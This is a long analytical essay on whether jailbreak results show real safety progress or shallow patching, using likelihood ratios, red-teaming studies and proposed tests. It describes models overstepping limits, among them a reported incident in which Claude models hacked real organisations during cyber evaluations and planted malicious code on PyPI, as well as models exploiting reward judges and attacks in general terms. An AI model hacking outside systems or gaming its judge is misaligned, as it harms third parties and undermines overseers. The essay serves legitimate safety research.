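Because of the logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens this prompt only slightly. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, a bad component with a weight of one in a billion gives a prompt of about five sentences. Reducing the weight a thousandfold, to one in a trillion, adds only one or two more. These values lie within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues consider possible for Meta's Llama models.

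They also tried the method on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't extract a bad component from it, so they trained a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with that copy's sentences. A few sentences were enough to make the original behave badly too, and a protective instruction at the start delayed this by about one sentence. The main experiment used disagreeable statements, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how easily the method would get a model to produce a nerve-agent recipe.

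The theorem guarantees only that a prompt can bring the model to the level of its bad component. Suppose harmful answers score −1, refusals score +1, and the bad component has an average score of −0.2. That component gives harmful answers 60 per cent of the time, so the theorem guarantees a rate of about 60 per cent. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter first claimed the paper had proved that a suitable prompt can raise the probability of any possible behaviour as close to 100 per cent as the attacker likes, but retracted this after rereading it.

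The result also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't guarantee a long and accurate set of instructions. It depends on the mixture assumption, and nobody has shown that a heavily trained model still contains a component that behaves badly under every prompt. It applies to the model alone, not to a separate classifier that blocks the answer. Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to a system that picks the best of n answers, which adds only log n to the sum in brackets, but that system always shows one of the answers, while a classifier can block them all.

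We also learn little from the theorem about how hard a working prompt is to find. One participant in the discussion replied that harmful inputs always exist somewhere. A cryptographic system has one too, the correct password, and is secure because finding it takes too much computation. Developers could in principle protect a model in the same way. Wolf and colleagues show that a badly behaved copy of the model can produce the prompts, which makes the search easy for someone who can train such a copy. An attacker targeting a closed product would have to train a substitute and hope that it resembled the original.

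Limiting prompt length might help in theory, but the commenter who made the retraction notes that developers keep increasing how much text a model can read. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the length needed, so shorter jailbreak prompts may work.

Wolf and colleagues estimate that β was about five times higher for the safety-trained Llama model than for its pretrained version. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, so that fewer sentences are enough to bring it back.

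The theorem assumes a mixture in which good behaviour dominates, and it derives the possibility of a jailbreak from the traces of bad behaviour that remain. The derivation doesn't depend on whether the dominant component cares about the rule. This matters for the argument about inner misalignment because, if the assumptions hold, we should expect a successful jailbreak from a model with a sincere default character as well as from one without.

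### Two models with the same jailbreak rate

Imagine two models that attackers jailbreak equally often. The first sincerely tries not to help people do serious harm, but it is gullible. The second is indifferent to harm, but its developer has trained it to refuse requests that look like known harmful ones. In the table, each faces 100 attacks that tell a false story and 100 that change only the form of the request. The numbers are invented.

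| Type of attack | Successes against the sincere model | Successes against the drilled model |
|---|---|---|
| False story that would justify helping | 10 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Change of form, with the harm still obvious | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 |
| Total | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The kinds of jailbreak that succeed can distinguish the two models, though the total number can't. A sincere model should change its answer when the apparent facts change, but not when only the wording does. The drilled model's answer depends on how closely the prompt resembles its training examples, so an odd format could get it to comply even when the danger is obvious.

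Real results are harder to interpret because developers know the common templates and train against them. One-shot persuasion worked on Opus 4.8 about 18 times as often per attempt as static templates did. That looks more like the sincere model, but with enough of this training the indifferent model would show the same pattern, because its remaining weaknesses would be wherever the training had not yet reached. A fair test would use changes of form that no developer has seen, which an adaptive attacker is good at finding.

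It would be more informative to tell the model the truth partway through its answer. Suppose a false story has persuaded it to start a harmful answer, and a trusted source then tells it that the story was false. The sincere model should stop and warn someone if it can, while the drilled model might continue, because a half-finished harmful answer followed by a correction doesn't resemble the requests it learned to refuse. The developer would have to keep this test out of training, because a few hundred examples could teach either model to stop.

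A developer could also test a model on a new kind of harm by inventing a fictional technology, explaining its dangers in a document, and then asking for help misusing it. A model that cares about harm should apply the rule to the new danger. A drilled model would have no examples to match. It might still refuse if it recognized familiar warning words, so the test would need to avoid them.

Pope's suggestion that a well-meaning system avoids what would corrupt it also leads to a test. Researchers could give a model a way to pass doubtful requests to a stricter checker, with some loss in its task score when it does. The sincere model has a reason to use the checker when it can't verify a story, but the drilled model has one only if training rewarded using it. Asking the models whether they want to be jailbroken would be almost useless, because both would have learned to say no.

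Measuring a model's internal states could help, if the results are interpreted carefully. A sincere model that missed the danger should register the request as harmless, while a drilled model might register the harm and help anyway. But a sincere model that believed the grandmother story would also register napalm as dangerous, and would help because it thought the user already knew the recipe. Researchers would need to measure whether the model judges that helping is right in this case, and current detectors mostly measure whether the subject is harmful.

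The models should also differ in how they learn from mistakes. After its developer explains a few confidence tricks, the sincere model should become more suspicious of other tricks, because it already has a reason to avoid being fooled. The drilled model should improve mainly on attacks like those in the new examples. A developer could measure this by training each model on one family of attacks and then having adaptive attackers use the others.

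## How strongly the gap favours one reading over the other

Both readings can explain why static attacks now mostly fail while adaptive attacks still succeed. The gap favours one reading only to the extent that we would expect it more if that reading were true.

A fever is typical of both influenza and malaria, so it does little to tell a doctor which of the two a patient has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the general rule. A finding E supports one hypothesis over an incompatible rival only if the first made E more probable than the rival did, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the support is:

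likelihood ratio = P(E | progress reading) / P(E | shallow-patch reading).

We update by multiplying the odds we gave the progress reading before the finding by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The absolute size of the probabilities doesn't matter. A finding with a probability of 40 per cent on one reading and 80 per cent on the other shifts the odds as much as one with probabilities of 4 and 8 per cent.

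### Why static success should fall on either reading

Developers train their models against attacks that have already worked. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) lists this among the standard defences and adds that companies often update deployed models without announcing it as new attacks appear.

Patching individual prompts limits what a static test can show. Suppose a test consists of 100 published prompts, and a developer has trained its model to refuse 95 of them one by one. The model will fail on at most five, even if a slightly different version of every prompt still works. A model that had learned a general rule against helping with serious harm would get much the same score. The test can identify a developer who hasn't addressed known attacks, but it can't show whether a careful developer's model was trained to follow a general rule or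 to refuse particular prompts.

Maple and colleagues keep the attacks in the MLCommons benchmark secret because developers can train on public prompts and tune their models to satisfy a public judge, and either would raise a score without making the model more robust. Secrecy only partly solves the problem. The benchmark draws its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so developers can still train on the same techniques without seeing the exact prompts. Timm and colleagues reworded public prompts, which made their test harder to pass by memorising, but the reworded prompts relied on the same mechanisms.

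A fall in static jailbreak success is still slightly more likely if the progress reading is right, because a model that had learned something general would also resist old attacks that nobody had specifically patched. But the difference is small as long as companies have strong reasons to patch every attack that circulates.

### Why adaptive success should persist on either reading

Image classifiers pose a much simpler version of the problem. Researchers agree on what counts as success, and they usually let the attacker change each pixel only slightly, for example by at most 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues report that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved.

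Language models are harder to defend in several ways. The attacker can write any text. Because text comes in separate units, a program can't easily find the worst input by making small adjustments. Skilled people still find stronger attacks than programs do, so a developer can't easily generate the best attacks in bulk and train against them. A model that had sincerely adopted the rule against helping with serious harm would still be a neural network with these weaknesses.

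Rando and colleagues consider an argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors. An image classifier has to label some pictures "guacamole" but never cats, whereas a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb in any context. If this were right, the survival of jailbreaks would count more heavily against the progress reading. They reply that dangerous knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent questions. That reply seems strong for requests that can be split up, but it is weaker for a model that gives the whole recipe at once.

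They also distinguish average-case progress, which makes ordinary failures rarer, from worst-case security against the best available attack. They think the field may have improved the average case but has barely improved the worst. In test results, this combination would look roughly like the static-to-adaptive gap, which can arise whatever goals the model has learned.

### A worked example

The figures below are illustrative, not measured. They start from even odds and assume both readings are about the model itself. On the progress reading, safety training has taught the model a general disposition to refuse, which unusual inputs can still disrupt. On the shallow-patch reading, the model refuses only what resembles its training examples.

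| Finding | Probability on the progress reading | Probability on the shallow-patch reading | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the progress reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static success falls | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.06 to 1 |
| Adaptive success persists | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.98 to 1 |
| Hardening in one domain doesn't carry over to others | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.49 to 1 |

The first two findings are weak evidence in opposite directions. Together they leave the odds at about 0.98 to 1, which lowers the probability of the progress reading from 50 per cent to 49.5. The third finding halves the odds and takes the probability to about 33 per cent. Its probability is only 0.40 if the progress reading is true, because we would then expect some carry-over between domains, but the figure shouldn't be much lower, since companies spend more on some domains than others. The uneven improvement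 between versions of Grok is an example of this type of finding, though a filter may explain it.

Readers may prefer different numbers, but as long as both readings give a finding a probability of at least 0.90, the likelihood ratio is between 0.90 and 1.11, and the finding can't change the odds by more than about a tenth. To show that the gap is strong evidence, someone would have to argue that it would be surprising under one of the readings.

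The results that didn't occur would have been stronger evidence. The probability that adaptive attacks would stop working was 0.10 on the progress reading and 0.03 on the shallow-patch reading, so that result would have multiplied the odds in favour of progress by 3.3. The probability that static success would stay high despite years of effort was 0.05 on the progress reading and 0.10 on the shallow-patch reading, so that result would have halved the odds. The tests were therefore worth running, even though nearly everybody should have expected the results.

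The strength of the evidence also depends on which rival view is being tested. *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default* argues against alignment by default, which makes a bolder prediction than the progress reading. If persistent adaptive success had a probability of only 0.30 under alignment by default, the likelihood ratio against that view would be about three to one. So the post may be right that jailbreaks count against alignment by default, but they may still be almost no evidence for or against the more modest claim that training has made real progress and left a robustness problem.

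A likelihood ratio also doesn't determine what anyone should believe. After seeing both halves of the gap, someone who was 80 per cent confident in the progress reading would fall to 79.7 per cent, and someone who began at 20 per cent would fall to 19.7, so they would disagree about as much as before. Some statisticians, called likelihoodists, think researchers should report only the ratio and leave each reader to combine it with their own starting odds. That would suit this dispute, where much of the disagreement comes from earlier views about how neural networks learn.

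### Findings that depend on each other

Multiplying ratios, as the table does, is correct only when the findings are independent given each reading. Independence here means that, once we assume a reading is true, learning one finding doesn't change how probable the other is. The University of Dundee's *Parallel evidence schemes*, a teaching text on forensic science, warns that a mistaken assumption of independence gives misleading results and that anyone who makes it should justify it. When findings do depend on each other, as Renooij (2016), in *Evidence Evaluation*, explains, the second probability has to take the first finding into account:

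P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁, H).

Suppose two studies, each of a different company, find that hardening in biology did not carry over to chemistry. The first result halves the odds of the progress reading over the shallow-patch reading, from 0.98:1 to 0.49:1. But both results may have the same cause, such as an industry-wide decision to spend the safety budget on biology, so once we know the first, the second is likely on either reading. If its probability is then 0.85 on the progress reading and 0.95 on the shallow-patch reading, the ratio is 0.89 and the odds fall only to about 0.44:1. If the results were independent, the second would halve the odds again, to about 0.24:1.

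Dependence between the two halves of the gap hardly matters. However the findings are connected, the probabilities in the table put the chance of seeing both between 0.85 and 0.90 on the progress reading, and between 0.87 and 0.90 on the shallow-patch reading. The combined ratio is therefore between 0.94 and 1.03. Two findings that are each almost certain on either reading can't combine into strong evidence. Ignoring dependence causes the largest errors when each finding is strong evidence by itself, and those are the findings people are most tempted to add up.

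The gap is the difference between the static and adaptive success rates, so it adds no evidence once both rates are in the calculation. Treating falling static success, persistent adaptive success and the large gap as three separate pieces of evidence would count the same data twice.

Studies can also depend on each other because they share instruments. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on the kinds of answers that attacks produce, and found that the judges did no better than chance on average. If ten studies rely on the same judge, they may all repeat its mistakes, and ten agreeing results could provide little more evidence than one. Renooij shows that errors from ignored dependencies sometimes cancel out, so a simple product isn't always far wrong. But we would have to know the dependencies to tell when the errors cancel.

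### Readings about different layers

The rule for comparing likelihoods applies to incompatible hypotheses, but both readings can be true of the same product. A company might add a classifier that stops nearly all known attacks, while the model behind it has learned only to refuse familiar wording. The fall in static success would then be real progress against misuse, but the shallow-patch reading would also be true of the model, so there would be no point in arguing about which reading the product's success rate favours.

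This objection is correct, and stating both readings separately for each layer would address it. For the whole product, the question is how much effort it takes to get harmful help. For the model, it is whether resistance extends beyond the cases in its training. Even for the model alone, one reading may not fit every kind of request. The model could have a general disposition to refuse help with weapons but only memorised patterns for fraud, so it would be more useful to ask how many kinds of request each reading covers.

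### Deciding in advance what "shallow" means

A reading that fits every possible result can't gain support from any of them. For example, someone could attribute a successful jailbreak to shallow training and a failed one to the developer having patched that case. The probabilities a reading gives to an experiment's possible outcomes must add up to 1, so anyone who gives 0.80 to hardening that doesn't carry over must give 0.20 to hardening that does, and must count that result against the reading if it occurs.

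The progress reading also becomes unfalsifiable if its supporters call every successful attack a mere robustness failure. They too need to say which failures would change their minds.

Vague claims cause a milder form of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the claim that a coin's chance of heads is exactly 0.65 with the claim that it is more than 0.65. The exact claim gives every series of tosses a definite probability, but under the loose one the probability depends on how much weight we give to each possible chance above 0.65. "Safety training is shallow" is similarly loose. The probability of a failure to carry over might be 0.95 on a strong version, where the model has memorised specific prompts, and 0.50 on a mild version, where it has learned rough categories of attack. If the probability is 0.40 on the progress reading, the ratio of that probability to the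 shallow reading's is 0.42 for the strong version and 0.80 for the mild one. Someone who argues for the mild version but uses the strong version's ratio is exaggerating the evidence.

Researchers use "shallow" in at least four senses, so they should choose one before anybody sees the data from a test. They should also set a threshold in advance, for example that training against one family of attacks counts as shallow if it cuts the success rate of other families by less than a quarter. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but choosing one after seeing the results is worse.

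### What a fair test needs

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) attribute the field's slow progress to vaguely defined problems, complicated evaluations that others can't repeat, and a tendency to put more effort into breaking the newest commercial models than into comparable work on open ones. They propose studying narrower problems with measurable outcomes, alongside broader assessments, and sharing benchmarks and leaderboards.

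The first complaint, from Schwinn and colleagues, is that jailbreak tests mix alignment with robustness, which bears directly on the two readings. When a model answers a borderline request under attack, the attack may have overcome its tendency to refuse, or the model may never have treated such requests as harmful, and the measured success rate includes both cases.

One way to distinguish the two readings is to replace harmful output, as the sign of a successful attack, with something a program can check exactly. A researcher could train a model never to reveal a certain random string, attack it, and search the output for the string. The test would need no judge, and other laboratories could repeat it on the same open model. It would measure only robustness, because keeping an arbitrary string secret has nothing to do with values. But running it alongside an ordinary jailbreak test would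 help compare the readings, because it would show how often to expect a model to break a rule it has no moral reason to keep.

Critics of narrow tests object that real attackers don't keep to a fixed number of words, so a defence could do well on an artificial problem and fail in use. Rando and colleagues present this objection fairly and answer that a field which can't solve a carefully limited problem has little hope of solving the unlimited one. That answer is good enough for choosing between the two readings, because the test only has to be one whose expected result differs between them.

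The procedure also has to be fixed beforehand. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the evaluation method could move the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) add that small sets of requests and inconsistent methods can make a fair comparison impossible.

An unreliable measurement pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1. Take the finding with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.80, and suppose that the experiment reports the truth 80 per cent of the time. The chance that it reports a failure to carry over is

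0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.44

on the progress reading, and by the same sum 0.68 on the shallow-patch reading. The ratio is then 0.65 instead of 0.50. If the experiment is right only half the time, both figures are 0.50 and the result is worthless, however many requests it covers.

Schwinn and colleagues want experiments that anyone can repeat, but developers can train on any prompts that are made public. Maple and colleagues publish their scoring rules and measured error rates, withhold the prompts, and keep full records for authorised auditors. This seems a reasonable compromise for testing the two readings. It would work better if the developer supplied the same model before and after a round of safety training, with the classifiers switched off, because an outsider comparing two finished products can't tell what changed.

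### Observations that would separate the readings

Each observation in the table has clearly different probabilities on the two readings, provided that researchers test the model without outside filters.

| What to measure | More probable on the progress reading | More probable on the shallow-patch reading |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance in domains that a round of safety training left out | It rises there too | It rises only in the domains trained |
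| Success of a published attack and of a secret one that uses a different mechanism | Both fall together | The published one falls and the secret one doesn't |
| Answers to harmless requests in the format of a known jailbreak | The model helps | The model refuses because of the format |
| Resistance of the rule against serious harm, compared with an arbitrary rule that received equal training | The rule against harm holds up better | Both fail about equally often |
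| Adaptive success as the requested harm becomes more serious, with equal training at each level | It falls as the harm grows | It stays about the same |
| Expert time needed for each new attack after successive rounds of patching | It keeps rising, even for new kinds of attack | It returns to about the same level each time |

The third row comes from Maple and colleagues, who raise the possibility that a developer might train a model to recognise the features of a jailbreak and reject any prompt that has them, even a request for a cake recipe. This is easy to test, because it needs no dangerous requests and almost any judge can tell whether a model has supplied a cake recipe. A refusal would be weaker evidence if only attackers used the format, because a sensible model might refuse such a prompt too.

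Comparing the rule against harm with an arbitrary rule about a random string is the most direct test of whether a rule's content matters to the model, but it is hard to run fairly. Pretraining includes many discussions of harm and none of the random string, so researchers can equalise only the training that comes later. If the rule against harm held up better, a supporter of the shallow-patch reading could say that pretraining had merely given the model more examples to match. Researchers could address that objection by using attacks in formats that rarely appear in text about harm.

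Expert time is the easiest of these measures to collect, because red teams already record it, but changes in it have the most alternative explanations. The time could rise because experts run out of easy ideas, or fall because they have better tools. Researchers could control for this by having the same team attack an older model again in each round, without using attacks already published against it.

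Several tests for distinguishing a sincere model from a drilled one would also work here, such as revealing halfway through an answer that the user's story was false. Researchers should choose their tests before they know which ones favour their side, and should report every test they run. If someone tries twenty comparisons and publishes only the three that favour one reading, three such results were likely under either reading, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

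## What each reading predicts about more capable systems

The two readings disagree more about future models than about present ones. On the progress reading, more capable models should be better at recognizing tricks and applying their rules in new situations. On the shallow-patch reading, more capable models will meet more situations their training never covered, and will do more damage when they fail.

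### When attackers also get better models

People can use one model to attack another, so attackers benefit from progress in AI too. On the progress reading, defenders should at least keep pace, because a model that understands a request better should be harder to fool. On the shallow-patch reading, general ability should give a target little protection, and stronger attackers should keep finding inputs that the target's training missed.

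In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. They first trained the attackers to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide their skill. The attackers then tried 50 harmful requests on each target, using four methods that imitate human red-teamers, with up to 25 tries per request. The researchers measured each model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

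An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its own score. Against any one target, success depended on the difference between the two scores. To calculate that difference, Panfilov and colleagues transformed each score p with the function logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)], which stretches out differences near 0 and 100 per cent. If the attacker scores a and the target scores t, the capability gap is

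δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and the share S of requests that the attacker breaks follows

logit(S) = kδ + b.

On the median line across their targets, k is 1.73 and b is −0.79. They used a score of 89.8 per cent to stand for a human attacker. Putting that score into the formula gives these predictions:

| Target's MMLU-Pro score | Capability gap | Predicted share of requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
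| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

An attacker who never improves therefore succeeds much less often as the target becomes more capable, while one who improves as fast as the target still succeeds on nearly a third of requests (the second row). On these figures, a company is safe only while its model is much more capable than any model its attackers can use. Panfilov and colleagues point out that each much stronger open-weight model puts existing products at greater risk.

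The strength of this relation seems to conflict with AISI's finding that science scores explained less than a tenth of the variation in models' resistance. The range of models may account for the difference. Panfilov and colleagues tested models that differed greatly in ability, from one with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3. Among leading models, which are closer in ability, the effort each company puts into safety could easily matter more. Effort mattered in their data too. Four early Llama models resisted attacks far better than their scores would predict, probably because one generation refused too readily and another had been trained against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

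The formula also treats general ability as a measure of attacking skill, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that specialised training could break that link, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-Red. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and then trained with about as much compute as OpenAI's recent models use in reinforcement learning. In self-play, it earned rewards for successful attacks, while the models it attacked earned rewards for resisting and finishing their original tasks. In scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red succeeded far more often than human red-teamers and more often than GPT-5.5.

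OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the attacker's success rate in the competition scenarios fell below 4 per cent. Tests on material left out of training are better evidence for choosing between the two readings. OpenAI excluded all attacks on coding agents, one dataset from each other area, and the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89 per cent in the best one. Resistance is more likely to extend to excluded attacks like these if the progress reading is correct.

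The result is limited partly because the defender trained last. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained against GPT-Red. GPT-Red could still query GPT-5.6 during the test, but a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder opponent. Nearly all of these results also concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, and AISI still found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6.

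AI can improve attack methods as well as carry them out. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents did their own research on attack algorithms and produced some that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against an open safeguard model, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 80 per cent of requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with at most 50 per cent for the older ones. The new algorithms require a copy of the target model, which limits their use against closed products. The paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any new defence.

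The evidence suggests that defenders can keep up, but not through more capable models alone. OpenAI's gains came from safety training on the scale of its largest training runs. Robustness can also fall between versions, as it did when Fable 5.1 lost much of what Fable 5 had gained. Zhu and colleagues also found that jailbreaks reduce the abilities of stronger models less, so a successful attack on a stronger model is more useful to the attacker.

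### Whether more reasoning makes models harder to trick

If a model has learned a general rule, more time to reason should help it notice that an unfamiliar request falls under that rule. If it has learned only to recognise familiar requests, it has little to reason from, and the extra time may give it more chances to argue itself into complying.

The first large study, by OpenAI, mostly supported the hopeful view. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini thought, without training them against the attacks. In one group of tasks, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker could write anything between the markers, and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. With enough reasoning,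 the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero.

But when another model rewrote requests for harmful help after each failure, it usually succeeded within a few tries, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unclear rules rather than weak resistance. Once the attacker removes the harmful purpose, the request may be for general information that the policy allows, but the scoring program still counts an answer as a successful attack. They compare a reasoning model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law better but not to fix a vague one.

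The results against human attackers fell somewhere in between. Forty red-teamers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three middle levels. Doubling the number of attempts an attacker needs is useful, but it falls far short of the near-perfect results on arithmetic.

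Later studies examined when reasoning helps. In OpenAI's earlier tests, altered images still fooled a version of o1 39 per cent of the time at the longest reasoning setting. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, suggest that a model can't reason its way out of an attack that has already corrupted its understanding of the input. They told three image-reading models to ignore any text in a picture, then altered the picture to force the models to produce a set phrase. The instruction made the attack much harder against the model with the most previous training against altered images. It barely helped the model with some such training, and the attack succeeded completely against the model with none. So reasoning seems to multiply the robustness a model already has and to add little if it has none.

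Reasoning can also give attackers something new to exploit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that longer reasoning also makes smaller open models more robust, but the effect reverses if the intermediate steps are exposed. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026), prompt injections that imitated a model's own style of reasoning succeeded up to 50 per cent of the time, while similar standard injections never did. GPT-Red found the same kind of trick. After training on its attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted them 95.9 per cent of the time in one test, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, so a developer can largely fix this weakness once it knows about it.

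Two studies from 2026 reach opposite results on harmful requests. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran known jailbreaks on open models with reasoning switched on and off. The models refused almost every plain request in both settings. When an attack scrambled the text of the request, however, Qwen3-8B refused 92 per cent without reasoning and only 57 per cent with it. Refusals by GLM 4.6 fell from 95 to 71 per cent. The researchers argue that a long chain of reasoning draws the model's attention away from the original input. Part of the drop could have a simpler cause. A model must unscramble a request before it can comply, and reasoning makes it better at that.

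*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on harmful requests whose meaning emerged only when the model combined several pieces of a long text. When the whole request appeared in one place, the models almost always avoided carrying it out. When the request took the most demanding kind of inference to work out, they avoided it about half the time in short texts and 40 per cent of the time in the longest. They were good at reconstructing harmless requests from similar pieces, so most of the failures probably didn't come from misunderstanding. More reasoning helped a great deal here, raising GPT-oss-120b's rate of safe responses from 27.0 per cent at low reasoning effort to 64.6 per cent at medium and 80.4 per cent at high.

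These last figures fit the progress reading well, since the model applied its rule to a request it had to infer. The remaining fifth and the variation between models are harder to explain on that reading. On short texts that required the most demanding kind of inference, GPT-5.2 responded safely 92 per cent of the time, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only 28 per cent of the time, slightly less than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. Better reasoning evidently doesn't make a model safer unless training has connected the two.

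### Misbehaviour with no attacker

Pope argues that training good values usually involves no adversary, so it matters how models behave when nobody is trying to trick them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth case. All four happened during tests of hacking skill, in which a model had to retrieve secret text from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. They ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

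In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, to get its fictional target to install it. To register an account, it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number before finding a free email service that the site had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently belonging to security companies that scan new software. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

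Anthropic at first thought the models had simply mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it instead blamed what it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only 1 per cent of its actions.

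The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with changes. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, they added signs that the internet was real. In 88 per cent of runs, up from 11 per cent, the model wrote that its target might be real, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. A blunt statement that the host was on the public internet worked much better. After reading that statement, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when placed immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent of the time when placed three turns earlier.

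This partly resembles a jailbreak, in which the attacker often tells a false story that makes a harmful act seem acceptable. Here the people who ran the test accidentally supplied part of such a story by saying that there was no internet access, and Mythos 5 added the rest by explaining away what it saw. In both cases, a model can recognise the danger when asked about it separately and still go ahead. The fading effect of the reminder also resembles how a few words of a harmful answer can lead a model to complete it.

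But nobody searched for an input that would make Mythos 5 fail, and nobody asked it to attack an outsider. The pressure came from a task that it could not easily finish, so the incident is better evidence about the model's priorities than most jailbreaks. A well-meaning but gullible model should stop once it learns that the story is false. Mythos 5 stopped when someone stated the truth outright, but not when it had only strong evidence. A person who cared about not harming strangers would have checked at the first serious doubt, and Mythos 5 never tested systematically whether its surroundings were real. Jailbreaks also involve a weak link between recognising harm and refraining from it, but I would call this a different failure, and a developer could make jailbreaks very rare and still have a reckless model.

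In the other incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, while an unreleased research model did test whether the internet was real but reached the wrong conclusion. The research model broke off its attack when it recognised a company's name. That was partly luck, because it stopped in only 5.5 per cent of reruns from the same point. When researchers gave this model an approved way to abandon an impossible task, it used that option every time, soon after its target went offline.

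Such failures seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This is only limited reassurance, because a model can't attack outside systems from an environment with no connection to them. The set-up mistake also wasn't necessary for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

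The rate of severe harm doesn't follow ability across models. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Opus 5, 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 21 per cent for the older Opus 4.6. These rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour. The two newest models also acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this case.

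Training explains at least part of the difference. Anthropic had built exercises that reward a model for stopping when a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. A version trained on a wider set of these exercises averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with about 4.1 for the released model. A fault that shrinks with better training fits the progress reading. But Anthropic's pre-release checks missed the fault because they had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signals about what was real, and the shallow-patch reading predicts failures in untested situations.

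### When the model learns to fool its judge

So far the attacker has been a person, or a model that a person told to attack. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that ordinary reasoning models can already plan and carry out jailbreaks of other models with little help, including some models of their own generation. A more troubling possibility is that a model, without being asked, attacks the systems that train and check it.

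*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that most plans for aligning a powerful AI rely on helper systems. In RLHF, for example, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the main model trains to get high scores from it. The helper is also a neural network, so it presumably goes badly wrong on some inputs, as every such system has so far. Some of those errors will give high scores to bad behaviour. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so it will tend to find those errors and make the behaviour more common. The main model then learns to get high scores from the helper instead of doing what people wanted.

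This argument doesn't require the model to have bad intentions. Training is itself a kind of adaptive attack on the judge, since each update responds to the judge's latest scores, and it makes an enormous number of attempts. Suppose one in 10,000 possible answers is a cheat that the judge rates above every honest answer. A sample of ten answers has a 0.1 per cent chance of including a cheat. A sample of 100,000 is almost certain to include one, and from then on training favours it.

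FAR.AI used its own judgement to rate several approaches on how easily the main model could exploit its helper and how strongly training would push it to do so.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to do so | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
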